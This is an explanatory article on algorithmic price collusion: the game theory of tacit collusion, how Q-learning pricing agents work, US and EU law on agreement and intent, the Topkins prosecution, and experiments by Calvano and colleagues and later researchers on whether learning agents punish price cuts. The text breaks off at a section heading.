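# How learning agents come to collude, and whether that counts as intent

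## Collusion, agreement and intent, and how software learns to set prices

Algorithmic collusion is a term from economics and competition law for pricing programs that hold prices above the competitive level, much as a cartel would. Sellers of airline seats, hotel rooms and goods on online marketplaces have long used software to set prices. Much of this software only follows rules that a person wrote, but some of it learns by trying a price, recording the profit and shifting toward the prices that have earned the most. In simulations, including a 2020 experiment on a market with two sellers, two learning programs competing with each other have settled on high prices, although nobody told them to and they exchanged no messages.

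Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) introduces the problem with a town where two widget merchants would both earn more if they raised their prices together. They meet in a tavern to discuss it, but drop the plan because price-fixing is illegal. For more than a century, US law has mostly tried to prevent price-fixing by banning such meetings. But two learning programs can arrive at the same high prices without such a meeting.

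People call the result collusion, but economists and lawyers use the word differently. Economists mean a way of pricing, while lawyers look for an agreement and criminal prosecutors also look for a guilty state of mind. A market can show collusive pricing even if no one made an agreement or had a guilty state of mind.

### Why high prices can hold without a promise

In a simple example, two sellers offer similar goods that cost nothing to make. A seller that charges p dollars while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units a day. If each picks the price that earns it the most today, given what the other charges, both charge $4, and each sells eight units and earns $32. This is the competitive price, at which neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. It is above cost because the goods differ a little, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of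 its customers. A single owner of both shops would charge $6, the monopoly price, and earn $36 from each. Any price above $4 is supracompetitive.

At $6, each seller is tempted to undercut the other. If one drops its price to $4.50 while the other stays at $6, it sells nine units and earns $40.50. Sellers who considered only today's profit would therefore not stay at $6 for long.

Sellers who meet every day can look further. Suppose each follows a simple rule: charge $6 as long as the other does, and after any price cut charge $4 forever. Economists call this a trigger strategy. A seller who undercuts gains once and then loses a little in every later period. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the seller puts on the next period's profit compared with today's. The period after next then counts for d², the one after that for d³, and the sum d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d).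 The high price holds if

one-period gain from undercutting ≤ d/(1 − d) × per-period loss afterwards.

In the example the gain is $4.50 and the later loss is $4 a day, so the condition holds whenever d is at least about 0.53, which is the same as d/(1 − d) being at least 1.125. This is easily met. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, d/(1 − d) is more than 7,000 for a seller that can respond to its rival once a day. Milder rules work too. Under many of them, a seller responds to a price cut with a few periods of low prices and then returns to the high price, which is the usual form of a reward-punishment scheme.

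This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Panner (2018), in *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep*, defines it similarly, as effective coordination "without any communicated understanding". It is a problem of markets with few sellers. Farrell, in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, describes a market of a hundred firms in which a price cut would win one firm 990 sales if nobody responded. Even if each of the 99 rivals fights to regain the ten sales it lost, the firm still gains 980, because the rivals mostly take customers from one another. With two sellers, the rival can take customers back only from the firm that cut its price.

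Sellers need little patience to sustain the monopoly price of $6, but the theory does not predict that every two-seller market will charge it. The same reasoning supports $5 or $5.50, and $4 forever is also stable. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem, and it does not explain how the sellers would come to expect the same price. Sellers must also be able to detect a price cut in order to respond to it. The economist George Stigler built a well-known 1964 model around secret discounts, which a rival can infer only from the customers it loses. Human sellers have traditionally dealt with both difficulties by talking, and prosecutors look for evidence of those conversations. Posted online prices make price cuts much easier to detect. Whether learning programs can coordinate on a price by trial and error is an empirical question.

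### How a program learns a price

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. For a pricing agent, the action is setting a price and the reward is the profit it earns in that period.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest versions. The agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, or state, such as "both sellers charged $6 last period", and each column stands for a price. The cell Q(s, a) holds the agent's current estimate of all the profit that will follow, with later profit discounted by d, if it charges price a in state s and from then on always picks the price that looks best. After each period the agent revises one cell:

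new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + d × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the state the market has moved into, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest number in that state's row. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example both charged $6 yesterday, with d at 0.95 and α at 0.1. Today the agent tries $4.50 and earns $40.50. The cell for that choice held 700, and the best entry in the new state's row is 640, the value of $32 a day forever at this d. The bracket comes to 40.5 + 0.95 × 640 = 648.5, so the cell drops from 700 to 694.85. The cell for staying at $6 would move toward 720, the value of $36 a day forever. After enough repetitions, $6 has the higher value in the table, provided that the rival responds to undercutting with low prices. The trade-off from the trigger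 condition enters through the calculation of discounted profit, although the rule contains no term for the rival's profit and no instruction to threaten anybody.

The numbers in the table start out arbitrary, so an agent that always chose the price that looked best could get stuck on a poor one it happened to try early. Designers therefore add exploration, which means the agent sometimes picks a price at random to learn what it earns, often with a probability that shrinks over time. Once the designers switch off learning and exploration, the agent follows a frozen policy, a fixed rule that assigns a price to every state. A frozen policy is convenient evidence because an investigator can test it in any situation, including ones that never arose in the market, and see what price it sets.

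Two features of this set-up matter for the dispute over collusion. Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and its surroundings do not change their behaviour. A rival that is also learning does change its behaviour, so nobody can use the general theorem to predict where two such agents will end up. The designer's choice of states also limits what an agent can respond to. An agent whose table has no record of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, because it cannot distinguish the period after a cut from any other.

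### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts treat the three nouns as a single requirement of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), one of the hotel software cases, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed the standard descriptions of agreement, including "meeting of minds" and "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal per se, which means that courts do not weigh its harms against its benefits.

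Firms that only watch and match each other's prices, a practice called conscious parallelism, do not break antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1954, in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount*, that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but that such behaviour is not itself an offence. In a 1993 case it described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Page (2020), in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, writes that perhaps the most frequent confrontation in modern antitrust litigation is between plaintiffs who allege that a few large firms agreed and firms that reply that any coordination was mere interdependence.

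Conspirators rarely leave a signed document, so plaintiffs must usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Courts then require plus factors, meaning evidence beyond the parallel prices. The Third Circuit gives a non-exhaustive list of three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy. The first two can be weak evidence in a market with few sellers, because every firm there has a motive to keep prices high, and even an independent firm would hold back from a price cut if it expected rivals to match it. The court acknowledges that in such markets these two factors may largely restate the interdependence that the law permits, although some acts against self-interest show more than that. Plaintiffs must therefore often rely on the third kind, such as signs that the firms exchanged assurances.

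Learning programs fit badly into this scheme. Two agents that hold prices at $6 show parallel conduct, and their motive comes from code that sets each one to maximise profit, but they give each other no assurances.

Companies can match each other's prices without colluding, even tacitly, in the economist's sense. Panner uses the example of an airline that introduces a fee for checked bags. If the fee is a better way to charge customers, it is profitable whether or not other airlines copy it, and their copying shows only that they noticed it. By contrast, a general price rise on a commodity is profitable only if other sellers follow. The same test is useful for software. If a program's high price would earn more than a lower one even against a rival that never reacts, coordination isn't needed to explain the high price.

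Agreements can also run through a third party. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the competitors are the spokes, and the hub is a supplier, customer or agent they all deal with. For the conspiracy to count as price-fixing among competitors, there must also be a rim, which is an agreement among the spokes. The classic case is *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on the cinemas that showed their films later and more cheaply. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it among themselves. The Supreme Court still found an agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan needed all of them, and each went along. A shared pricing program is an obvious candidate for the hub, and the hotel software cases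 depend on whether there is a rim.

European Union law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a 1972 case against dye makers, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Exchanging pricing plans can be enough. But the court has held since the 1970s that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or are likely to do, as long as it does not contact them, directly or indirectly, to influence their conduct or reveal its own. Two programs that react only to posted prices seem to be lawful under this rule too, though they are closer to the legal limit than in the United States.

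### Turner, Posner and the order no court could write

The US rule came partly from an argument between two scholars. In 1962 Donald Turner, then the leading antitrust authority in the country, asked whether interdependent pricing could be an agreement under Section 1. As Panner recounts, Turner accepted that the statute's wording might stretch that far, but he objected to the remedy. A seller with two or three rivals would be irrational to ignore how they will react. Although a court can order firms to stop meeting, it cannot sensibly order a manager to set prices as though the rivals did not exist. According to *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (1996), Turner also thought that supracompetitive prices were inevitable in some markets.

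Richard Posner, then an associate professor at Stanford, replied in 1969 that tacit collusion should be illegal. He gave two reasons. First, Stigler's work suggested that having few sellers does not automatically lead to high prices. If sellers must act to reach and keep high prices, the law can address those actions. Second, Posner argued that Turner had exaggerated the problem of remedies. In a 2002 opinion, written as a federal judge, Posner described a seller's price rise as an "offer" that rivals "accept" by raising their own prices.

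Posner held the position for more than forty years. In 2013 the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow defended a similar one in a book, arguing that coordinated pricing should be judged by its economic effects, whatever form the communication took. Posner then gave the position up, having decided, according to Panner, that Turner had been right about remedies. Posner (2015) put this later view into a judgment for the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. Courthouse News quotes the opinion as warning that a duty not to collude tacitly would turn antitrust law into "a scheme resembling public utility price regulation", in which judges would have to decide what prices ought to be.

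Turner's point was about a human mind, which cannot unlearn that rivals react, but a programmer can remove that knowledge from a pricing program. A court could order a firm to delete rivals' past prices from the agent's states. It could also order the firm to fix d at zero, which would remove later profit from the update rule and make d/(1 − d) zero as well. An expert could check compliance by reading the code. The firm would have to run a different program, but nobody would have to behave irrationally.

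That answers Turner's objection in the form he gave it, but the version in the 2015 opinion is harder to answer. A program that cannot see rivals' prices also cannot undercut them, and undercutting is how competition lowers prices. Some simple programs reach high prices without threats, so an order that removed the means of retaliation would not affect them. And to judge whether the rewritten program was acceptable, a court would need some benchmark for the price it should produce, which would put the court back in the role of a utility regulator. Rules on inputs and design look more promising than rules on outcomes, since a judge can apply them without choosing a price.

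A workable remedy would not settle liability. Turner argued that courts should not stretch the word "agreement" to cover interdependent pricing. If his argument fails for software, courts have one less reason for restraint, but the statute still requires an agreement.

### Intent is a separate matter

An agreement requires at least two parties, whereas intent belongs to one, and either can exist without the other. Two rival managers may each buy a pricing program hoping that the other's program will follow every price increase. If they have not communicated with each other, Section 1 does not apply to them. Posner wrote in a 2015 opinion that a firm may raise its price "counting on its competition to do likewise".

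In US law, intent matters most in criminal cases. The leading decision is *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978). Makers of gypsum board had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. The trial judge told the jury that if the effect was to raise or stabilise prices, the law presumed an intent to do so. The Supreme Court rejected this instruction because a criminal conviction requires proof of the defendant's state of mind, although a civil violation can rest on either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect. The Court took its terms for state of mind from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that ranks fault in four levels. The examples on the right apply these levels to pricing software.

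| Level of fault | Meaning | A manager who hands pricing to a learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | Chooses the program in order to end price competition with a rival |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | Has seen tests in which the program reaches cartel prices against the rival's software nearly every time |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | Reads a warning from the engineers and launches anyway |
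| Negligence | Misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never asks how the program behaves against another one |

The Court held that in criminal antitrust cases, knowledge of the probable consequences is enough to establish intent if the harmful effects occurred, but recklessness or negligence is not. To establish intent in ordinary price-fixing prosecutions, the government now has to prove only that the defendant knowingly joined the conspiracy.

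European law requires less than intent. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may fine a firm up to 10 percent of its annual turnover for an infringement committed "intentionally or negligently". It can therefore fine a firm that should have recognised that its conduct restricted competition, whether or not anyone in the firm wanted that result. This makes a large difference for learning software, because carelessness about what a program will learn is much easier to prove than a wish for it to collude. But an enforcer must first show that there was an agreement or a concerted practice.

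### Topkins, the easy case

In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), people supplied every element of the collusion. David Topkins was a director at a California company that sold posters through Amazon Marketplace, Amazon's site for outside sellers. The company and its competitors used commercially available software that collected rivals' prices for a product and then applied rules the seller had set. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), the document that charged him, Topkins and representatives of other poster sellers discussed prices and agreed to fix them. To carry out the agreement, they agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and Topkins wrote code to make his company's software price accordingly. The sellers then exchanged information on prices and sales to check that everyone complied. The scheme ran from about September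 2013 to January 2014.

The software carried out an agreement its users had already made, as a mailed price list might have done in an earlier cartel, and it learned nothing. The users reached that agreement in their conversations, and Topkins's intent was clear from the code, which he had written to carry it out. Without the conversations, the charge would describe a seller whose software tracks competitors' prices and follows a rule, which is lawful and common.

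He pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) lists the elements of the offence, and the mental element is that he "knowingly became a member of the conspiracy". The parties put the affected sales at only $575,000, and the government agreed to recommend a fine of $20,000. The Department announced the case as its first criminal prosecution aimed specifically at a conspiracy in e-commerce. It later charged Trod, a British poster retailer, and its owner, who had also agreed with competitors on which algorithms to use.

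## The 2020 experiment in which two learning programs raised prices together

The poster sellers in *Topkins* agreed on prices before they wrote the code. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied whether programs could arrive at high prices without any agreement. They put Q-learning agents into a simulated market, usually two at a time. Each agent's only goal was its own profit, and the agents could not exchange messages. The agents almost always ended up charging more than the competitive price.

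The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had already reported in 2008 that Q-learning agents held back output, which raises prices. But their agents held back even more when they had no memory of past actions and so could not retaliate. This suggested that the agents had simply failed to learn the best strategy, and a firm would probably soon drop a program with that fault. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined their own agents' strategies as well as the prices.

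### The market and its benchmarks

Customers in the simulated market can buy from seller 1, buy from seller 2 or buy nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 serves this share of the customers:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Economists call this logit demand and often use it to study real industries. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different the products are. If it were smaller, more customers would switch for the same price difference. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per period.

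A seller that takes its rival's price as given earns the most when p₁ − 1 = 0.25/(1 − q₁). In the competitive benchmark, both sellers follow this rule, and each charges about 1.47, serves 47 percent of the customers and earns 0.223. A single owner of both products would replace q₁ with the products' combined share, because it keeps a customer who switches from one product to the other. It would therefore charge the monopoly price of about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each product. The share of customers who buy nothing would rise from 6 to 27 percent.

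When its rival charges the monopoly price, a seller earns the most in a single period by charging about 1.66, which wins 62 percent of the customers and a profit of about 0.41. That is 0.074 more than it would earn by staying at the monopoly price. If the rival then charged the competitive price forever, the seller would lose about 0.114 in every later period. By the trigger condition, this threat is enough to deter undercutting whenever d is at least about 0.39. The researchers set d at 0.95, so a rival that had learned to retaliate could easily make undercutting unprofitable.

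### How the agents learned

Each agent chose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43, slightly below the competitive price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. It remembered only the previous period, so a state was the pair of prices that it and its rival had charged in that period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 states. The agent's table had one cell for each possible price in each state, or 3,375 cells in total. The researchers initially filled these with the profits the agent would expect if its rival chose prices at random.

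In period t, an agent explored with probability e^(−βt). The researchers tried every combination of 100 values of β and 100 values of the learning rate α. They ran most of their detailed tests at α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004. At that setting, the agents explored all the time at first, 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and less than 2 percent of the time after a million. An agent visited each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

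A session ended when neither agent had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods if that never happened. Nearly all sessions met the first condition, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and then studied the frozen policies.

### What they charged

The main measure is the profit gain, (π − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), where π is the average profit per agent once prices have settled. The profit gain averaged 0.85 in the setting the researchers studied most closely, which means each agent earned about 0.32 per period. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across all combinations of the learning settings α and β, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of them.

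Prices moved less of the way toward the monopoly level than profits did. When both agents settled on the same constant price, the most common one was 1.78. That is 68 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it yields about 87 percent of the extra profit that the monopoly price would bring, because profit changes little near its peak. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market and trained 1,024 pairs of agents. They measured prices instead of profits and found an average collusion index of 0.67, close to what a shared price of 1.78 would give.

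The pairs coordinated in different ways. Both agents charged the same price in every period in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent, the prices were constant but unequal, and in the rest they repeated in a cycle, usually two periods long.

If the threat of retaliation supports these prices, they should fall when retaliation is impossible or when the agents give little weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases. As they lowered d, the profit gain fell steadily, and at 0.35, just below the trigger threshold, it was 0.16. Most of the remaining gain may come from the list of allowed prices, which omits the exact competitive price. Two agents that choose the next price up already have a gain of about 0.12. At still lower values of d the gain rose slightly, which the theory does not predict. The researchers suggest that d also affects how quickly the agents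 learn.

The researchers then removed the agents' memory, and the gain was 0.185. Agents of this kind therefore price close to the competitive level when they cannot respond to each other, although some other programs without memory reach high prices.

### What happened after a forced price cut

The researchers also used an impulse-response test to check directly for retaliation. They froze both agents' policies, forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, and then let both agents follow their policies again. The forced price was the one that would earn that agent the most in that period.

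Suppose both agents charge 1.78. If one cuts its price to about 1.60, the most profitable cut for a single period, its profit rises from 0.32 to 0.35. In the next period the other agent drops its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, and the first agent charges slightly more than that rather than returning to 1.78. At prices around 1.55 each earns only about 0.25, so one period of low prices costs the first agent more than it gained from the cut. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the agent that made the cut loses 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. The cut lost money in about 94 percent of sessions.

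Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern as a reward-punishment scheme. The agents never learned a trigger strategy, in which a price cut leads to permanently low prices. An agent that explores will sooner or later cut its price by accident, and a trigger strategy would then trap both agents at low prices, so pairs that learned while both were still exploring needed a way back to the high price. In 92 percent of sessions, the two policies led back to the usual prices from all 225 states.

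The researchers had two more reasons for calling the response a punishment. First, after a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further in the next period, which a system only drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do. Second, harsher responses correlated with higher profits across the learning settings (0.76). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same drop and recovery in nearly all of their pairs but dispute that it is a punishment.

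### Whether either agent could have done better

A high price could still be a mistake if an agent was missing a more profitable strategy. To check this, the researchers held one agent's learned policy fixed, calculated the best reply to it, and compared that reply with what the other agent did. When both agents play their best replies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

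By this test, 50.5 percent of the sessions ended in an equilibrium. In the others the agents were usually close, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent of discounted profit. These figures cover only the states the agents visit once prices have settled. The agents almost never met a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the best reply in all 225 states, including those that arise only after an unusual price. This failure weakens the comparison with a cartel, because in the standard theory a threat is credible only if carrying it out is the best choice when the time comes. The researchers answer that even across all states the average loss was below 2 percent.

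The researchers also separated the pairs and gave each agent a new partner from another session, with exploration turned off but learning left on. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and the researchers concluded that the coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". As the agents adapted, the gain rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time, though it stopped somewhat below its old level. It recovered fully when the researchers turned exploration back on.

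Training typically took 850,000 periods in the experiment, which would be about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. No firm would wait that long, but a simulated session takes only seconds of computing, so a firm could train its agent before using it. The rematching test suggests that such an agent would not collude with an unfamiliar rival at once. It would first have to learn in the real market and lose some profit in the meantime, although it would learn much faster than an untrained agent.

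### More sellers and less stable markets

Theory predicts that tacit collusion becomes harder as a market gains sellers or becomes less predictable. The agents' results mostly match this prediction, but collusion declines gradually. The figures below come from the online appendix by Calvano and colleagues.

| Market | Profit gain | Sessions in which a forced price cut lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.85 | 94% |
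| Three sellers | 0.64 | 88% |
| Four sellers | 0.56 | 90% |
| Two sellers, moderate random changes in demand | 0.80 | 88% |
| Two sellers, large random changes in demand | 0.70 | 84% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random, staying about 1,000 periods | 0.58 | 43% |

The drop in gain from two sellers to three is partly a learning problem. A third seller increases the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and the researchers had left the amount of exploration unchanged. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three sellers reached a gain of 0.75. In early laboratory experiments with people, pairs of sellers often colluded tacitly, groups of three rarely did, and groups of four almost never did. Some later experiments, though, found groups of three or four people who did about as well as the agents.

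Entry and exit weakened the supposed punishments more than anything else in the table. Prices stayed well above the competitive level, but the agents barely responded to a forced price cut, and the cut was profitable in more than half of the sessions. Retaliation therefore cannot fully explain the high prices in that market.

Unequal costs had less effect than economists would expect. Firms with different costs usually find it hard to coordinate, because they must settle on relative prices as well as a general level. When one seller's unit cost was half the other's, the gain fell only to 0.76. The less efficient seller gained more relative to its competitive profit. Maximising joint profit would have required the lower-cost seller to expand and the other to shrink, and the agents had no way to compensate each other.

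### Sellers that take turns

In the 2020 experiment, both agents set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, doubted that real pricing programs would do this and had two Q-learning agents take turns. The agents sold identical products, so customers bought from the cheaper seller, and production cost nothing. Each agent could charge one of seven prices from 0 to 1, and its state was the rival's current price, so its table had 49 cells.

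Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and in 241 of these the sellers earned the highest joint profit possible. Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs. The sellers undercut each other for several periods before prices returned to the monopoly level, and the seller that had cut its price first lost money overall. In each run, the price jumps back in one step, but the jumps come at different times, so the average over all runs shows a gradual recovery.

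When the agents can choose among 25 prices, however, almost no run ends in an equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them raises its price sharply, and then they start undercutting again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, and it is common in petrol prices. In Klein's runs the same seller makes the costly increase every time, while the other benefits from it. Average prices remain above the competitive level, but these runs are not collusive equilibria by Klein's definition, because one of the sellers could do better with a different strategy.

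Gonzalo Ballestero's 2026 article *Algorithmic collusion under sequential pricing and stochastic costs* added random changes in production costs to a market of this type. The sellers still earned profits above the competitive level, but coordination became harder as costs grew less predictable.

### Newer learning methods

Q-learning with a table is slow because each experience changes only one cell. What an agent learns about a rival's price of 1.78 doesn't change its estimates for 1.82. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so one experience also changes the estimates for similar situations. A firm buying a learning program today would be more likely to get one of this kind. Studies from 2025 disagree on whether such programs collude less.

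Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three learning methods in the same logit market. Q-learning with a table colluded more than either of the two deep methods, a deep Q-network and proximal policy optimization. The deep Q-network estimates the same values as the table but uses a neural network. Proximal policy optimization, a popular method, adjusts the pricing rule directly in small steps, and it seemed less prone to collusive prices than the deep Q-network. On this evidence, the 2020 result may be due largely to the use of an older learning method.

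Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, tested agents with different settings. In most experiments both agents have the same learning rate and explore equally often, though competing firms would have no reason to choose the same settings. When the settings differed, it was difficult for both agents to earn profits above the competitive level. (Klein, by contrast, reports similar results when the two agents have different learning rates.) Grondin and colleagues then gave an agent a second objective and had it learn to model how the other agents behave. All sellers again earned high profits, which depended less on the settings. So a more advanced program can also make collusion easier, depending on the objectives its designer gives it.

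Demand may matter as much as the learning method. Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared four pricing algorithms in three standard two-seller markets with changing demand, because they consider the algorithms' behaviour under realistic demand largely unstudied. For now, nobody can tell whether a product will raise prices just from knowing that it uses reinforcement learning. An investigator would have to test the particular program with the settings the firm used and against the rivals it faced.

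### Why lawyers took notice

In an ordinary cartel, members who catch another member undercutting them may start a price war and then restore the old price. The impulse-response test seemed to show two programs doing the same, although nobody had designed them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, an essay for competition specialists, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) argued that the risk was real, though still hard to measure, and that antitrust agencies should not dismiss it lightly. A US court would still have no evidence of an agreement. But the programs' pricing seemed to be tacit collusion in the economist's full sense, which courts had tolerated partly because it was thought so hard for people to achieve.

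The experiment also suggested a new kind of evidence of collusion. Klein explains that cartel law concentrates on communication because the collusive strategy is usually hidden in managers' heads, while high prices can have innocent causes. With learning agents there may be no communication, but an investigator can examine the strategy. Calvano and colleagues proposed that agencies and courts require firms to hand over their programs, then test them in a simulated copy of the market. They argued that this would lower the risk of condemning innocent firms, so the law could be less lenient toward tacit collusion. The proposal relies on a test that can distinguish a punishment from other causes of a price drop, and later researchers doubt that the impulse-response test can do so.

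## Whether those programs punish price cuts

Many economists reserve the word collusion for high prices that sellers defend by punishing price cuts. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the economist Joseph Harrington, who says that firms collude when their strategies "embody a reward–punishment scheme". Whether learning programs resemble cartels therefore depends on what keeps their prices high. Two agents may hold a price because cutting it would cost them money, or only because neither has discovered that a cut would be profitable.

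In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues called the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious. They simulated two sellers of identical goods and varied how the agents explored. In one version, they filled the agents' tables with values that were far too high. Every price an agent tried then earned less than its table entry, so the agent moved on to other prices without any random choice. These agents still reached high prices when d, the weight on the next period's profit, was close to zero. Later punishment cannot have deterred them, so the collusion was spurious.

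When the agents explored at random, as in the 2020 experiment, they priced competitively at low values of d and earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit once d was high enough. The same dependence on d appeared in the 2020 experiment, and it is good evidence of genuine collusion.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the punishment explanation more directly in 2026. They trained each of their 1,024 pairs for two million periods and then examined the frozen policies.

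### Other causes of a drop and a recovery

The pattern from the 2020 experiment recurred in nearly every pair. After a forced price cut, the other agent lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Both agents returned to their usual prices in 1,006 pairs, taking fewer than five periods on average.

The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. A price rise sends customers to the rival, so human sellers would have no obvious reason to punish it. In 960 pairs, however, the other agent dropped its price from its usual level of about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already reported price wars after price rises. It also found that agents sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and responded to departures from those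 outcomes in the same way.

Calvano and colleagues replied that this is still genuine collusion, since even the textbook trigger strategy responds to any departure from the agreed price, including an upward one. They admitted that it is puzzling for agents to learn this by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept the point about trigger strategies. The result therefore does not rule out a punishment rule, but a price drop after a cut is weak evidence that the agent was responding specifically to the cut.

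The recovery is weak evidence too. Once the policies are frozen, last period's two prices fully determine the next two. Prices therefore follow a fixed path from each of the 225 possible starting points, and every path eventually repeats. In 914 pairs (89 percent), all 225 paths led to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, taking 14 periods on average, against 99 percent and five periods for the trained pairs. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but prices often return without training.

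The 2020 researchers took nearly the same result as a sign that the agents had learned to restore cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat it as the key evidence against a punishment scheme, which seems too strong. A scheme with temporary punishment would also lead back to the high price from every starting point, so the finding is compatible with both explanations.

The difficulty is easier to see in a market with only two prices, because one can list every strategy. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) lets each seller charge either the competitive price or the monopoly price of the 2020 market. A strategy then specifies a price for each of the four combinations of last period's prices.

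| Strategy | Both charged high | Own high, rival low | Own low, rival high | Both charged low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategy | high | low | low | low |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | high | low | low | high |
| Seller A in the example | high | high | low | high |
| Seller B in the example | high | low | high | high |

Win-stay, lose-shift is a forgiving punishment rule in which a seller keeps its price if its rival charged the high price and changes it otherwise. If one of two sellers using this rule cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price.

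Sellers A and B produce the same pattern. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and the high price after that. A loses money overall if d is above about 0.27. But A never responds when B undercuts it. B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period, instead of 0.338 at the monopoly price, so the high prices last only as long as B doesn't try this. An experimenter who also forced B to cut its price would notice the problem here, but with 15 prices they would have far more departures to check, including ones that last several periods.

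When den Boer and colleagues trained agents in this small market, 41 percent of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift and 2 percent learned the trigger strategy. About half did not reach an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a substantial share of the high prices came from pairs without a mutual punishment scheme.

### What the tables contain

With 15 prices, there are too many strategies to list, but a researcher can still read each agent's table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each agent's response to its rival's last price with the most profitable one-period reply. The correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. An agent that punished would also depart from that reply, so the low correlation alone proves little. The lack of any recognisable order in the entries away from the usual prices is more telling.

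The tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule. The researchers wrote two such rules by hand in tables of the same size, and both worked as intended. Under one, the agent charges the competitive price whenever its rival's last price was below a threshold. Under the other, it charges that price permanently after a single cut. On a chart, the entries in the handwritten tables formed clean bands, while those in the learned tables looked random.

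The researchers also had each agent play against a program that charged a cooperative price but would switch permanently to the competitive price after one cut. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77 percent) undercut this program within four periods and triggered the switch. An agent with a general rule for sustaining high prices would have kept prices high. But this test measures how agents respond to a threat, not whether they make one. It is also hard because a frozen agent, whose only input is last period's prices, cannot distinguish a program that will retaliate from one that never will until it has cut its own price.

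### Why a price cut can lose money and still leave a profit to be made

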